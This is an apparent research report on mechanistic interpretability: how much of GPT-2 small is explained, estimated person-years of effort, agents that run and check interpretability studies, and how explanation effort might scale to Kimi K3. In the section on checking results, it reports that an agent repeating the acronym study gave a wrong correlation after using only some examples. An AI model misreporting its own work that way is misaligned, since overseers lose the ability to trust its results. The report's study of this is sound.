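*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found that in several larger models, attention concentrates on the tokens with very large activations. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) explains why the first token is usually one of them. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention transforms it in the same way in every text. In Llama 2 7B, 99.65% of the vocabulary produced very large activations when placed first.

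### Behaviour outside the studied tasks

The best-known circuits may account for very little of GPT-2 small's performance on ordinary text. In *What Survives Distillation?*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) found that DistilGPT-2, a six-layer model trained to imitate GPT-2 small, chose the right name in only 35% of indirect-object sentences, compared with 95% for GPT-2 small. DistilGPT-2 still writes fluently, so fluent text clearly does not depend on the indirect-object circuit. Its perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles is 49, compared with 33 for GPT-2 small, which is an increase in loss of about 0.4. The study cannot show how much of that increase comes from losing the circuit, because DistilGPT-2 also has only half as many layers.

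Nobody has a list of everything GPT-2 small does, and average loss is a poor way to find what is missing. If a behaviour occurs once in 100,000 tokens and reduces the loss on that token by 5, it lowers the average by only 0.00005. An explanation could omit dozens of such behaviours and change the average loss by only a few thousandths.

The way dictionaries are trained can hide other behaviours. For *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), researchers trained eight dictionaries on GPT-2 small with passages of at most 128 tokens, although the model accepts 1,024. Those dictionaries could not learn features that appear only in longer texts.

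### Many behaviours at once

In ordinary text, many mechanisms contribute to the same prediction. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) measures how their contributions combine, mostly in a newly trained model with GPT-2 small's architecture. It counts each neuron and each of the 64 channels in every attention head as a component, for a total of 46,080.

Most of the components' contributions to the predicted token's score cancel out. The negative ones add up to about 20 times the net contribution. After cancellation, 53 components supply 90% of a typical prediction. Eight components are enough to produce the same token when Oskin zeroes all the others at that position, but eight random components never did so in 115 predictions. Oskin also finds that three quarters of what a layer adds to the residual stream is a fixed linear function of the layer's input, and regards this as housekeeping.

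These results suggest that individual predictions may be simpler than they look, but they do not explain what the remaining components do. The eight-component test measures only whether the most likely token stays the same, while the loss depends on its probability. Some opposing contributions are useful, such as those of the copy-suppression heads and entropy neurons. The eight components also get their inputs from earlier positions, where the whole model is still running. A prediction traced all the way back draws on 1–3% of the model, which here would be roughly 500 to 1,400 components.

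Even the indirect-object task, the most studied one, is not fully explained. Of the 14 heads that He and colleagues found could most shift GPT-2 small's answer on this task, three (6.1, 9.3 and 9.5) are not in the published circuit.

### More work or new ideas

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides reverse engineering into splitting a network into parts, describing what each part does and checking the descriptions. To fill some of the gaps in GPT-2 small, researchers mainly need to describe more of the network with existing methods. They could list stored facts, trace circuits for more behaviours and look for the remaining causes of first-token attention. This would be a lot of work, but much of it is repetitive enough to automate.

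More work of the same kind is less likely to show how to split the model into parts. Across the eight dictionaries trained on GPT-2 small's layer 8 residual stream, the loss recovered rose from 88% with 768 entries to 97% with 98,304, but the last doubling added only 0.3 percentage points. Attention rules that depend on a balance of many features also need a new form of description, and studying self-repair requires a better test than ablation. Interactions between features may be the hardest problem, because nobody has a general way to tell which of the billions of possible connections can be ignored.

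Altering the model, for example by removing its layer norms, avoids some of these difficulties. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) uses extra training to make a model's attention sparse, and can then identify the features behind a particular attention link in a prompt about the opposite of "large". Studying an altered model is a reasonable way to learn how such models work, but researchers would still have to show that the explanation applies to the original.

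### The missing whole-model test

Nobody appears to have combined the existing explanations into one replacement for all of GPT-2 small and measured its loss on ordinary text. The literature up to late 2026 seems to contain only partial replacements. The usual replacement models substitute only the MLPs and keep the original attention, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

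Goodfire replaced all 12 MLPs and kept the original attention patterns. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, does the same and reports that the transcoders capture about 70–80% of the variance in GPT-2's MLP outputs. Hayes and colleagues instead replaced attention patterns with programs and kept the MLPs.

Someone could now put the programs and the transcoders into the same copy of GPT-2 small. The OV parts and the embeddings would still be the original weights, and the transcoders would still be learned numbers rather than explanations. Going further would require written descriptions that predict when each transcoder feature is active, and current descriptions are far too vague to do that.

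*Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* shows how far natural-language descriptions of features fall short. Its transcoder for one MLP in Pythia-160M, a model similar in size to GPT-2 small, has 32,768 features, of which 32 are active at a time. If predictions based on the descriptions wrongly marked just 1% of the inactive features as active, they would add more than 300 false activations. The actual error rate was about 20%. Even after a statistical correction removed many false activations, the model predicted text only as well as it had after 10–15% of its training. The researchers rewrote only one MLP because they expected that rewriting all of them would make the model unusable.

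Researchers have therefore very likely explained only a small share of GPT-2 small, as the second premise of the yardstick argument claims. Nobody has measured that share, so any value of s used to estimate the work for a larger model is a guess.

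## How much work has been done, and how fast its pace is changing

Nobody has measured the effort spent on GPT-2 small either, though the yardstick argument depends on it just as much. People usually speak of "years of effort", which is accurate as calendar time but leaves out how many people worked on the model and how much of their time they spent on it. Published figures allow a rough estimate in person-years.

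### An estimate in person-years

More than 30 published studies examine GPT-2 small or retrained copies of it. This is a minimum, because there seems to be no full list. This report assumes an upper figure of 300.

Authors rarely say how long a study took. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris and Greenblatt say that a different kind of project, their first paper on safeguards against AI systems that work against their users, took two or three people about four months. They consider this total of 8 to 12 person-months unusually quick. Many of the GPT-2 small studies also covered other models, so half a person-year to one person-year seems a fair estimate for each.

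The largest organised effort was REMIX, a research sprint that Redwood Research held in Berkeley. In *Apply to the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX)*, Nadeau, Xander123 and colleagues (2022) planned for 30 to 50 people to explain behaviours of a language model, probably GPT-2 small. Participants would stay at least a month, and team leaders about two months. Redwood Research confirms that the programme ran in the winter of 2022–23. The table assumes that attendance matched the plan.

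| Source of effort | Low estimate (person-years) | High estimate (person-years) |
|---|---|---|
| Published studies | 30 × 0.5 = 15 | 300 × 1 = 300 |
| REMIX | 30 people × 1 month = 2.5 | 50 people × 2 months = 8.3 |
| Total | about 18 | about 310 |

The size of the field provides a check on the first estimate. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts technical AI safety research at about 300 full-time staff in 2022 and 600 in 2025. If the number rose by 100 a year from 2022 through 2026, the total is 300 + 400 + 500 + 600 + 700, or 2,500 person-years, across all technical safety research. If between 1% and 10% of that went into GPT-2 small, the model received 25 to 250 person-years of work. Those percentages are guesses, and some academics who study the model may not count as safety researchers, but the result is close to the first estimate.

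A reasonable range is therefore 20 to 300 person-years. This supports the first premise of the yardstick argument, that skilled researchers have spent much effort on the model, though the effort is large only by the standards of a small field. The 600 people in the 2025 estimate could do the same work in two weeks to six months. Some of the effort was also less skilled than the premise suggests. REMIX applicants needed no interpretability experience, and the first week was training.

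### What the effort was for

Most of these studies used GPT-2 small to test a method or explain one behaviour, and hardly any set out to reverse engineer the whole model. Shlegeris recalls urging the indirect-object paper's team to find the biggest circuit ever, which is a different goal from explaining as much of the model as possible.

Redwood also looked for behaviours that would be easy to explain, and in 2022 it asked the public to suggest more in *Help out Redwood Research’s interpretability team by finding heuristics implemented by GPT-2*. A good candidate had to occur in ordinary training text and follow a simple rule, ideally one that someone could write as a Python function. GPT-2 small also had to be able to do it, which ruled out a lot, since Redwood considered the model "frankly not that good at most things". Redwood already knew of six such behaviours: induction, acronyms, indirect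 objects, email addresses, subject–verb agreement and numbering citations. Researchers have since published studies of at least four of them.

Shlegeris had doubts about this approach even while recruiting for REMIX, and in the announcement by Nadeau and colleagues called it "streetlight interpretability", after the habit of searching only where it is easiest to look. Shlegeris suspected that behaviours that follow a simple rule are exceptions, and that language models get most of their performance from huge numbers of correlations.

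The evidence for this came from a study of how models with only two to four layers choose between "is" and "was". Greenblatt picked this choice because it accounts for a relatively large part of a model's loss. He rewrote each model as a sum of terms, starting with the effect of each word alone and then adding corrections for combinations of words, and read a great deal of web text to see what the terms were doing. He found many small rules that adjusted one another, and no obvious way to reproduce the model's probabilities except by training another model. The study is one of the few attempts to explain a behaviour chosen for its importance rather than its ease, but it is weak evidence because Redwood never published it and Greenblatt now thinks some of the methods were poor.

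Redwood was already discouraged by its low causal scrubbing scores, and it lost confidence in the whole approach at about the time of its big push. During a week's break in REMIX in December 2022, Shlegeris thought about whether the research made sense and became more sceptical. Shlegeris and Greenblatt now say that Redwood should probably not have worked on interpretability at all.

Several people have tried to explain why so few researchers aim for completeness. Gao, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, blames incentives. A researcher who adopts a stricter test may work harder for a result that looks no more impressive than an older circuit, so nobody wants to write that paper. Gao thinks the field has to solve this by giving more credit for rigour. The Alignment Research Center thinks ambitious researchers have put too little work into fully understanding slightly complex models,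 compared with partly understanding very complex ones. It suspects that one cause is confusion over what a full explanation would be. Shlegeris and Greenblatt say that when they considered specific uses for interpretability, there was often an easier method that did not require a detailed explanation.

These are opinions from people with research directions to defend, but they fit the record. Wang and colleagues, for example, left the study of the MLPs in their circuit to future work. A study that stops once it has demonstrated its method does not show that the rest of the model was too hard to explain, so years of effort are a poor measure of difficulty.

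The few projects that kept working on one target are better evidence, and they did run into trouble. They include Greenblatt's "is" and "was" study and the work of McDougall and colleagues on head 10.7, which still could not fully predict how strongly the head attends. If researchers explained the easiest behaviours first, the past record is also biased in the other direction, and each remaining behaviour will take more work than it suggests.

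### From hand analysis to learned dictionaries

The fourth premise assumes steady methods and a steady pace, but methods have already changed several times on GPT-2 small.

Wang and colleagues found their circuit largely by hand. From about 2023, automated circuit discovery programs did much of that search by removing connections one at a time and keeping those that matter for the behaviour. People still had to write the prompts, choose how to score the behaviour and work out what the remaining parts do. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) notes that each new task typically needs its own custom analysis, and tries to avoid this with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward which of GPT-2 small's 144 heads to ablate. Like the earlier methods, this finds heads without explaining what they do.

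With learned dictionaries, one training run now produces more features than anyone can read about. Goodfire's dictionary for GPT-2 small has 589,824 features. At ten minutes each, one person would need about 98,000 hours to describe them, or about 55 years of full-time work. Researchers therefore began using language models to write the descriptions, which cut the cost steeply. Hayes and colleagues paid about $150 for programs that imitate 1,664 attention heads in four models.

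### Agents that run their own experiments

An AI agent can do more of the work by choosing experiments as well as describing results. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built one on Claude Opus 4.1 and tested it on six published circuits. Three were GPT-2 small's circuits for indirect objects, greater-than and acronyms. The agent received a list of the parts in each circuit and had to work out what each part does.

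In each round, the agent read the latest results, wrote three to five hypotheses and chose the next experiments. It could patch activations, see where a head attends and write its own test sentences. For the indirect-object task, it tried sentences about a company and a client to see whether a head responded only to people. The agent averaged 14 tool calls per part. Claude then sorted the parts into groups with similar roles.

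A second language model, GPT-5, judged that the descriptions often, but not consistently, matched those of the human researchers. The agent did about as well as a simpler system in which Claude saw a fixed set of results and answered once, so being able to run experiments brought no consistent gain on this measure.

The test was flawed because Claude already knew at least one of the answers. When Haklay and colleagues asked it about the indirect-object circuit without giving it any results, it listed the heads from memory, naming all the S-inhibition and induction heads correctly but adding two wrong heads to the duplicate-token group. To see whether it also used the experiments, they mixed the real results with shuffled ones. Its descriptions became much worse when shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, so memory alone cannot explain its performance. Below that level, the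 shuffled results did little harm, which could mean that Claude remembered the answers or that it could still make out the real pattern.

The human answers were not always right either. Earlier researchers had labelled one head in the model Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but on 150 ordinary texts it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

Haklay and colleagues therefore devised a test that needs no human answers. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. The score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when the heads in each group are more interchangeable with one another than with heads in other groups. The table gives the scores for two of the GPT-2 small circuits.

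| Who grouped the heads | Indirect object | Acronyms |
|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Agent, average | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| Agent, best run | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Single answer, average | −0.08 | 0.00 |
| Single answer, best run | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Random groups | −0.28 | −0.18 |

On average, both systems did better than chance and clearly worse than people. Their best runs beat the human grouping of the acronym heads, but there are only eight of those heads and each system had 15 attempts, so some of this may be luck.

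Other agents revise feature labels. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, start from a label that a language model wrote in one attempt. Their agent writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, runs the model on them and revises the label when its predictions are wrong. One feature was first labeled as being about technology and troubleshooting, but the agent found that it responded to informal French. For another, the agent did not settle on a single label and reported that the feature probably had several meanings.

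A revised label ranked above the original for 64% of features when GPT-4o mini ran the process, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These figures are weaker evidence of improvement than they seem, because up to four revised labels competed with one original. If all five were equally good, a revised one would come first 80% of the time. The agent also revised the labels to score well on the same measures that decided the ranking. The features came from Google's Gemma 2 models. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also tried the method on neurons in sparse models, but not on GPT-2 small.

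### Who checks the results

Agents can also check research by running its code. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built a checking agent and gave it 30 pieces of interpretability research. Agents had produced 20 of them, ten by repeating published studies and ten by answering open questions. The other ten were code that people had released with their papers.

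More than 90% had at least one problem with reproducibility, and 80% had a problem with coherence, such as a conclusion that the results did not support. Often the code failed to run because a package was missing or the data had the wrong shape. Some faults were more serious. In one project, code meant to check whether examples suited the task only checked whether they were on a list. In another, an agent repeating the acronym study reported a correlation of 0.66, but the checker got 0.72 and found that the first agent had used only some of the examples.

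The failure rates partly reflect a strict rule, which counted a piece as failing if it failed any of the checker's three runs. Execution failures also appeared in the human code, so they are not unique to agents.

Bai and colleagues compared the checking agent with three of the paper's authors, who used the same checklist. The authors found 87 problems. The agent found 67 of those and 51 that the authors had missed. Its agreement with the authors was above 80%, but fell to about 45% when it could not run the code.

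The fourth premise is already wrong about candidate explanations, which now take far less work to produce. It may still hold for explanations that pass a strict test, since none of these studies shows agents increasing the share of GPT-2 small that has such explanations. The studies may understate what agents can do now, because Haklay and colleagues and Marin-Llobet and Ferrando used language models that were no longer the best by late 2026.

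As explanations take less work to produce, checking makes up more of the total work. In the study by Bai and colleagues, people needed an average of 2.2 hours to check each piece of research, far less than the half a person-year, or about 900 hours, that a study might take by hand. But if an agent can produce a study in an hour, checking takes about twice as long as the research, and one person working full-time could check only about 800 studies a year. Agents could do much of this checking, but rerunning a study shows only whether its results can be reproduced. A reproducible account of an attention head can still leave out most of what the head does.

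## Which measure of size to extrapolate from

The third premise of the yardstick argument, that a larger model takes more work to explain, is hard to doubt. The conclusion depends on how fast the work grows. A general estimate is

effort = E₀ × Sᵃ / g

Here E₀ is the total effort needed to explain GPT-2 small completely, S is the larger model's size divided by GPT-2 small's, and the exponent a sets how steeply the work rises with size. The productivity gain g is how many times faster people work on the larger model, for example because they have better tools. The simple estimate k × E / s is the case where a and g are both 1 and E₀ is the effort so far divided by the share explained.

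Nobody knows E₀, but a tenfold error in it changes the estimate only tenfold. The exponent a can matter far more. A model with a trillion parameters is about 8,000 times the size of GPT-2 small. Reverse engineering it would take about 90 times as much work if a is 0.5, 8,000 times as much if a is 1, and 65 million times as much if a is 2.

The estimate also depends on what S counts. A model with 8,000 times as many parameters usually has far fewer than 8,000 times as many attention heads, so counting heads has the same effect as counting parameters and using a smaller exponent.

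### From GPT-2 small to Kimi K3

Most developers of frontier models keep their models' dimensions secret, but the Chinese company Moonshot AI publishes its own. Its model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters and 93 layers with 96 attention heads each. The newer K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. According to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), it has the same number of parameters but uses a sparser kind of attention in some layers. The figures below are therefore for K3.

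K3 is a mixture-of-experts model. In 92 of its layers, it has 896 small MLPs, called experts, in place of one large MLP. At each token a router picks 16 of them, and two additional experts run every time. Each expert has 3,072 neurons, as many as a whole MLP in GPT-2 small. The remaining layer has an ordinary MLP with 33,792 neurons, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*. If the two permanent experts are as wide as the others, the number of neurons is

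898 × 3,072 × 92 + 33,792 ≈ 254 million

Only 18 experts per layer run on any one token, which gives 5.1 million neurons. About 97% of K3's parameters are in the experts that the router chooses from, so how they are counted affects most of the comparison.

The last column of the table gives the exponent a that would produce the same ratio if S counted parameters.

| What S counts | GPT-2 small | Kimi K3 | Ratio | Equivalent a |
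|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 144 | 8,928 | 62 | 0.41 |
| Width of the residual stream × layers | 9,216 | 666,624 | 72 | 0.43 |
| Neurons used per token | 36,864 | 5.1 million | 140 | 0.49 |
| Parameters used per token | 124 million | 104 billion | 840 | 0.67 |
| Bits needed to store the weights | 4 billion | 12 trillion | 3,000 | 0.80 |
| Pairs of heads in different layers | 9,504 | 39 million | 4,100 | 0.83 |
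| All neurons | 36,864 | 254 million | 6,900 | 0.88 |
| Pairs of neurons used at the same token | 620 million | 13 trillion | 21,000 | 0.99 |
| All parameters | 124 million | 2.8 trillion | 22,500 | 1 |
| Facts the MLPs could hold | 2.3 million | 67 billion | 29,000 | 1.02 |
| All pairs of neurons in different layers | 620 million | 32,000 trillion | 51 million | 1.77 |

The largest ratio is more than 800,000 times the smallest. Suppose that a complete explanation of GPT-2 small would take 1,000 person-years, and that 1,000 people could spend ten years on K3. With those 10,000 person-years, their productivity would have to rise by a factor of one tenth of the ratio. That factor is 6 if the work grows with the number of heads, 84 with the parameters used per token, 2,250 with all parameters and 5 million with all pairs of neurons. Nobody has shown a gain anywhere near 5 million. Dictionaries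 and automatic labels have plausibly already raised the output of candidate explanations by a factor of more than 6, though not the output of explanations that pass strict tests.

### Parameters, heads and neurons

Counting all parameters makes sense if each one adds about the same amount to explain. This is roughly true of stored facts, since the number of facts an MLP can hold grows almost in proportion to its parameters. The assumption fails when many parameters together perform one function. Researchers have explained a 227,000-parameter network that does modular addition, but not the Alignment Research Center's 432-parameter network.

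Some of the increase in parameters also comes from wider components. A typical neuron in K3 has 10,752 weights, seven times as many as one in GPT-2 small, but it is not obviously seven times as hard to explain.

Parameters used per token are a better measure of the work needed to explain one prediction, but they understate the work of explaining the whole model, because the next token may go to different experts. If the router used all 896 equally often, each would run on one token in 56, and two given experts in different layers would run together on one token in about 3,100. A complete explanation would have to cover every expert, but not each of the roughly 7 × 10³³ ways to choose 16 experts in a single layer, because the model just adds the chosen experts' outputs. The design could help researchers if each expert specialised in one kind of text, because they could then study the experts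 one at a time.

Counting heads gives the lowest ratio, but using that count means assuming that a head is a natural unit to explain. In GPT-2 small, about 90% of the heads do at least two jobs. Programs for all of K3's heads would cost about $800 at the price Hayes and colleagues paid for their Python programs, but they would describe only where the heads attend and explain very little of K3.

The heads in the two models also work differently. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that 69 of K3's layers use linear attention, in which a head keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of looking back at every earlier token. The other 24 layers, which are every fourth layer and the last, use full attention. An earlier Moonshot AI model, 58 times smaller, has the same pattern. What researchers learn about how each kind of part works should carry over to larger models built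 the same way, but they would still have to find out what each part has learned.

Neurons have the same weakness as heads, since many respond to unrelated things. But if Shone and Dunlap are right that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once, the ratio of 6,900 deserves more weight than the 62 for heads.

### Features and the size of dictionaries

Using the number of features as the measure assumes that researchers can split a model into the right units and that each unit takes about the same work. This is close to how people now use learned dictionaries. However, nobody knows how many features either model has. If a fixed number of dictionary entries per dimension were enough at every layer, the ratio would be only 72. But superposition allows the number of features to grow much faster than the number of dimensions, so the ratio could be far higher.

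Published scaling results support a higher figure. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on one layer each of GPT-2 small and several models that share GPT-4's design. With 32 entries active at a time, larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and adding entries reduced the error more slowly than in smaller models.

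Their fitted formula for GPT-4 shows how quickly the returns diminish. With 32 active entries and n entries in total, it works out at about

error = 0.20 + 1.49 / n^0.163

where an error of 1 means that the dictionary does no better than always guessing the average activation. The formula gives 0.42 for a dictionary with 131,000 entries and 0.30 for one with 16.8 million. An infinitely large dictionary would still have an error of 0.20. Gao and colleagues suggest that this remainder might be noise or some other kind of structure. Halving the rest of the error takes about 70 times as many entries.

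Larger dictionaries also need more training. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed grows roughly as n^0.65, where n is the dictionary size. The computation per token also grows about in proportion to n, so doubling the dictionary roughly triples the total computation. The number of tokens must eventually grow faster than this, because otherwise there would be too little text to train each entry.

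However, a dictionary's size is a poor measure of how many features a model has. Some entries are never active. Gao and colleagues note that one earlier dictionary had 34 million entries, of which only 12 million were in use. Dictionaries can also split a broad feature into narrower ones, as Bushnaq and colleagues' transcoders did.

Features with more than one dimension could inflate the count further. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) considers features that vary continuously, such as a position on a circle. An SAE can cover the circle with four entries, or with 24 that each cover a short arc. Using 24 gives a smaller error, but a person would still have only one circle to explain. In Goodfire's transcoder for GPT-2 small, one feature for the start year 11 and another for start years from 06 to 14 may likewise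 cover overlapping parts of a single scale.

Michaud and colleagues worked out when this would distort the count. They assume that the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to 1 / i^(1+α), and that the error on a continuous feature falls as 1 / n^β when the SAE uses n entries for it. If α is smaller than β, the number of features found grows in proportion to the dictionary's size. If β is smaller, most new entries go to continuous features that the dictionary already covers. In one simulation with a single continuous feature, a dictionary with 100 million entries found only 3 million features.

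When every feature is continuous and β is the smaller number, the number of features found grows as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

where N is the dictionary's size. With α at 0.5 and β at 0.05, a dictionary 22,500 times as large would find only about 1,100 times as many features. An estimate based on dictionary entries would then overstate the work about twentyfold.

It is unclear whether real dictionaries behave this way. Michaud and colleagues found a β of about 0.05 for artificial features shaped like hollow spheres. When they let the features vary in strength, which they consider more realistic, an SAE improved little beyond about two entries per dimension. They also found few nearly identical directions in a dictionary for one of Google's Gemma 2 models. The last two results suggest the problem is mild.

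Their estimate of α is less convincing. They plotted how often each dictionary entry is active against its rank, measured slopes between −0.57 and −0.74, and inferred an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But their formula gives a slope of −(1 + α), which is steeper than −1 for any positive α, so the measured slopes do not fit it, at least over the range of entries they used.

### Interactions between parts

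GPT-2 small has 66 pairs of layers, which gives 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers and about 620 million pairs of neurons. If researchers had to examine every pair of neurons, the work would grow roughly with the square of the number of neurons, and K3 would have 51 million times as many pairs. This is the strongest version of the third premise. It would be correct if most pairs interacted in ways that affected the output and followed no common rule.

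The circuits found in GPT-2 small are much sparser than that. The indirect-object circuits that Franco and colleagues traced for single prompts averaged 154 connections among 85 parts, which could form 3,570 pairs. These circuits had about three times as many parts as their pronoun circuits and 5.5 times as many connections. The number of connections would have grown about 3 times if it were proportional to the number of parts, and about 10 times if it were proportional to the square of that number. Connections therefore grew faster than parts but much more slowly than possible pairs. Two tasks in one model are too few to establish a trend, and the tracing method is designed to leave out weak influences.

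Large computer programs also have far more possible connections than actual ones, because each function calls only a few others. If neural networks are similar, each part has a limited number of connections that matter, and the work of reverse engineering grows roughly in proportion to the number of parts. Researchers would still need an efficient way to tell those connections from the many strong ones that do nothing useful.

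The number of pairs can also understate the work. The choice between "is" and "was" seemed to depend on combinations of several words, and the number of possible combinations rises even faster than the number of pairs. K3 also has attention residuals, which let its layers draw more heavily on some earlier layers than on others, depending on the text. In GPT-2 small, each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so apart from the layer norm, the strength of a direct connection between two features depends only on the weights. In K3, a researcher who had worked out a connection from the weights would also need to know when the model uses it.

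### The length of the explanation

A more direct measure is the length of the shortest explanation that is accurate enough. It counts a repeated mechanism once, however many neurons carry it out, and it includes an interaction only if the explanation needs it. The Alignment Research Center's surprise accounting applies this idea to tiny networks. Nobody can calculate this length for a language model, because that would require finding the explanation first.

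The weights set an upper limit. GPT-2 small's weights take up about 4 billion bits at the usual 32 bits each. K3 stores most of its weights in 4 bits each, and they take up about 12 trillion bits in total, 3,000 times as many. GPT-2 small would probably also work with fewer bits per weight, which would raise the ratio towards 22,500.

The shortest explanation of a model may be much shorter than its weights. Language models can handle new text, which a lookup table of training examples could not, so they must have learned rules simpler than the data. Unrelated facts are the exception because they don't follow from such rules.

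The length of an explanation probably overstates the work of extracting facts and understates the work of explaining rules. Once researchers know how a model stores one kind of fact and when it looks such facts up, a program might extract a million more of them with little human effort. A thousand rules that adjust one another would take up less space but could need far more work. Nobody knows how much of either model consists of facts and how much consists of rules.

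### Knowledge, rare skills and the loss

Another way to measure what there is to explain is by training data, assuming a model contains roughly what it learned from its text. The amount of text is a crude guide, because much of it repeats the same patterns and a small model cannot retain all of it. Storage capacity is a slightly better guide. If each expert in K3 could store facts as efficiently as a separate MLP of its size, then by the earlier formula for associative memory, K3 would have room for 67 billion facts, 29,000 times as many as GPT-2 small. This is an upper limit, because the training text may not contain that many facts worth storing.

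In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with artificial tasks, including modular addition. They varied how often the tasks appeared, from about 1,000 examples per batch of training text to one every ten batches. The models learned tasks in order of frequency, and only the larger ones learned the rare tasks. Small models learned a little from each rare example, but training on common text erased that learning before the next example appeared.

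In a simpler setting, Huang and colleagues proved that a model with room for N features does best to keep the N with the highest

utility = frequency of the task × importance of the feature to the task

A complex task spreads its importance over many features, so each feature has low utility and only a large model has room for them all. The features that K3 has and GPT-2 small lacks are therefore likely to be rarer than average, and many will belong to more complicated tasks. Each may also take more work to reverse engineer. To see 100 examples of a skill that a model uses once in 10 million tokens, a researcher would have to run the model on a billion tokens. This is a reason to expect an exponent above 1 even if the number of skills grows only in proportion to parameters.

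The opposite is true if researchers aim to recover only a certain share of the loss, because common skills account for most of it. In a theory called the quanta model, a language model is a collection of separate skills, learned from most to least common. Under the formula that Michaud and colleagues use for features, the loss that remains after the n most common skills is proportional to 1 / n^α. They cite two published estimates of how a language model's loss falls as its parameter count grows, 0.07 and 0.34, and either might serve as α.

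The table uses 0.34 and gives the number of skills a person would have to explain in two imaginary models. The smaller has a million skills and the larger has 22,500 times as many, which is the ratio of K3's parameter count to GPT-2 small's. The baseline is a model with only the most common skill.

| Loss recovered | Skills in smaller model | Skills in larger model | Ratio | Equivalent a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
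| 90% | 690 | 870 | 1.3 | 0.02 |
| 99% | 115,000 | 700,000 | 6 | 0.18 |
| 99.9% | 740,000 | 310 million | 415 | 0.60 |
| 100% | 1 million | 22.5 billion | 22,500 | 1 |

On these assumptions, recovering 90% of the loss takes about 1.3 times as much work in the larger model as in the smaller one, while a complete explanation takes 22,500 times as much. The figures for partial explanations are very sensitive to α. If α were 0.07, the ratio for 90% would be about 1,200. The calculation also treats skills as independent and equally hard to explain, which the work on rare and complex tasks gives reason to doubt.

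The largest GPT-4 dictionary of Gao and colleagues recovers 98.2% of the loss, measured from setting the activations to zero, but scored only 10% by training compute. Similarly, in the imaginary larger model, an explanation that recovered 99% of the loss would cover 700,000 of 22.5 billion skills (about one in 32,000), fewer than the smaller model has in total.

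## Whether larger models are harder to explain part by part

Comparing GPT-2 small and Kimi K3 by counting their parts assumes that one part takes about as much work to explain as another. K3 has 6,900 times as many neurons as GPT-2 small. If each of K3's neurons took ten times as long to explain as one of GPT-2 small's, explaining them all would take 69,000 times as long, and if each took a tenth as long, it would take 690 times as long. The third premise of the yardstick argument therefore also depends on whether parts get harder to explain as models grow.

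### Early results from large models

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, applied methods developed on small models to Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. They studied how it selects the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Activation patching and similar techniques still worked at that size and identified a small set of attention heads and MLPs that write the answer. Explaining the heads was harder. The best account was that some of them find the n-th item in a list, but it explained the heads only partly when the researchers replaced the usual letters with random ones. Researchers studying GPT-2 small had already met much the same problem with head 10.7, which they found easily but whose attention they could not fully predict.

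*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* used more than 130,000 human responses to measure how well people can interpret 767 units in nine image models of different sizes. Neither larger models nor larger training sets made the units easier to interpret. None of the other models were easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old, and the newest looked slightly worse. The study measured only one kind of interpretability, but it gives no sign that the parts of large networks are much easier or much harder to understand than those of small ones.

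### The case that neurons are mostly legible

GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1, supplied much of the early evidence that neurons are a poor unit to study. Its most famous neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped produce that evidence, argued that researchers had misread it. The neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of the debate. In another well-known example, the network seemed to store a car feature across several unrelated dog neurons for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination.

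Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to the architecture, keeping the model's size and training data the same. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were all broadly interpretable. The smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for particular cars. If language models behave the same way, a larger model has more neurons to describe, but each description is narrower and no harder to write.

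This is hard to reconcile with the older study, in which newer image models were no easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. The two assessments used different models and different judges, and Cammarata was looking at a network he had studied for years.

For language models, Cammarata counts poles instead of neurons. The Qwen models that Goodfire studied have gated neurons, which take two weighted sums of their input, pass one through a nonlinear function and multiply the result by the other. The product can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so a neuron can add its output vector to the residual stream or subtract it, and each sign counts as a pole. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, which has about 32 billion parameters, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Models with up to trillions of parameters,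 including Kimi K3, gave similar results.

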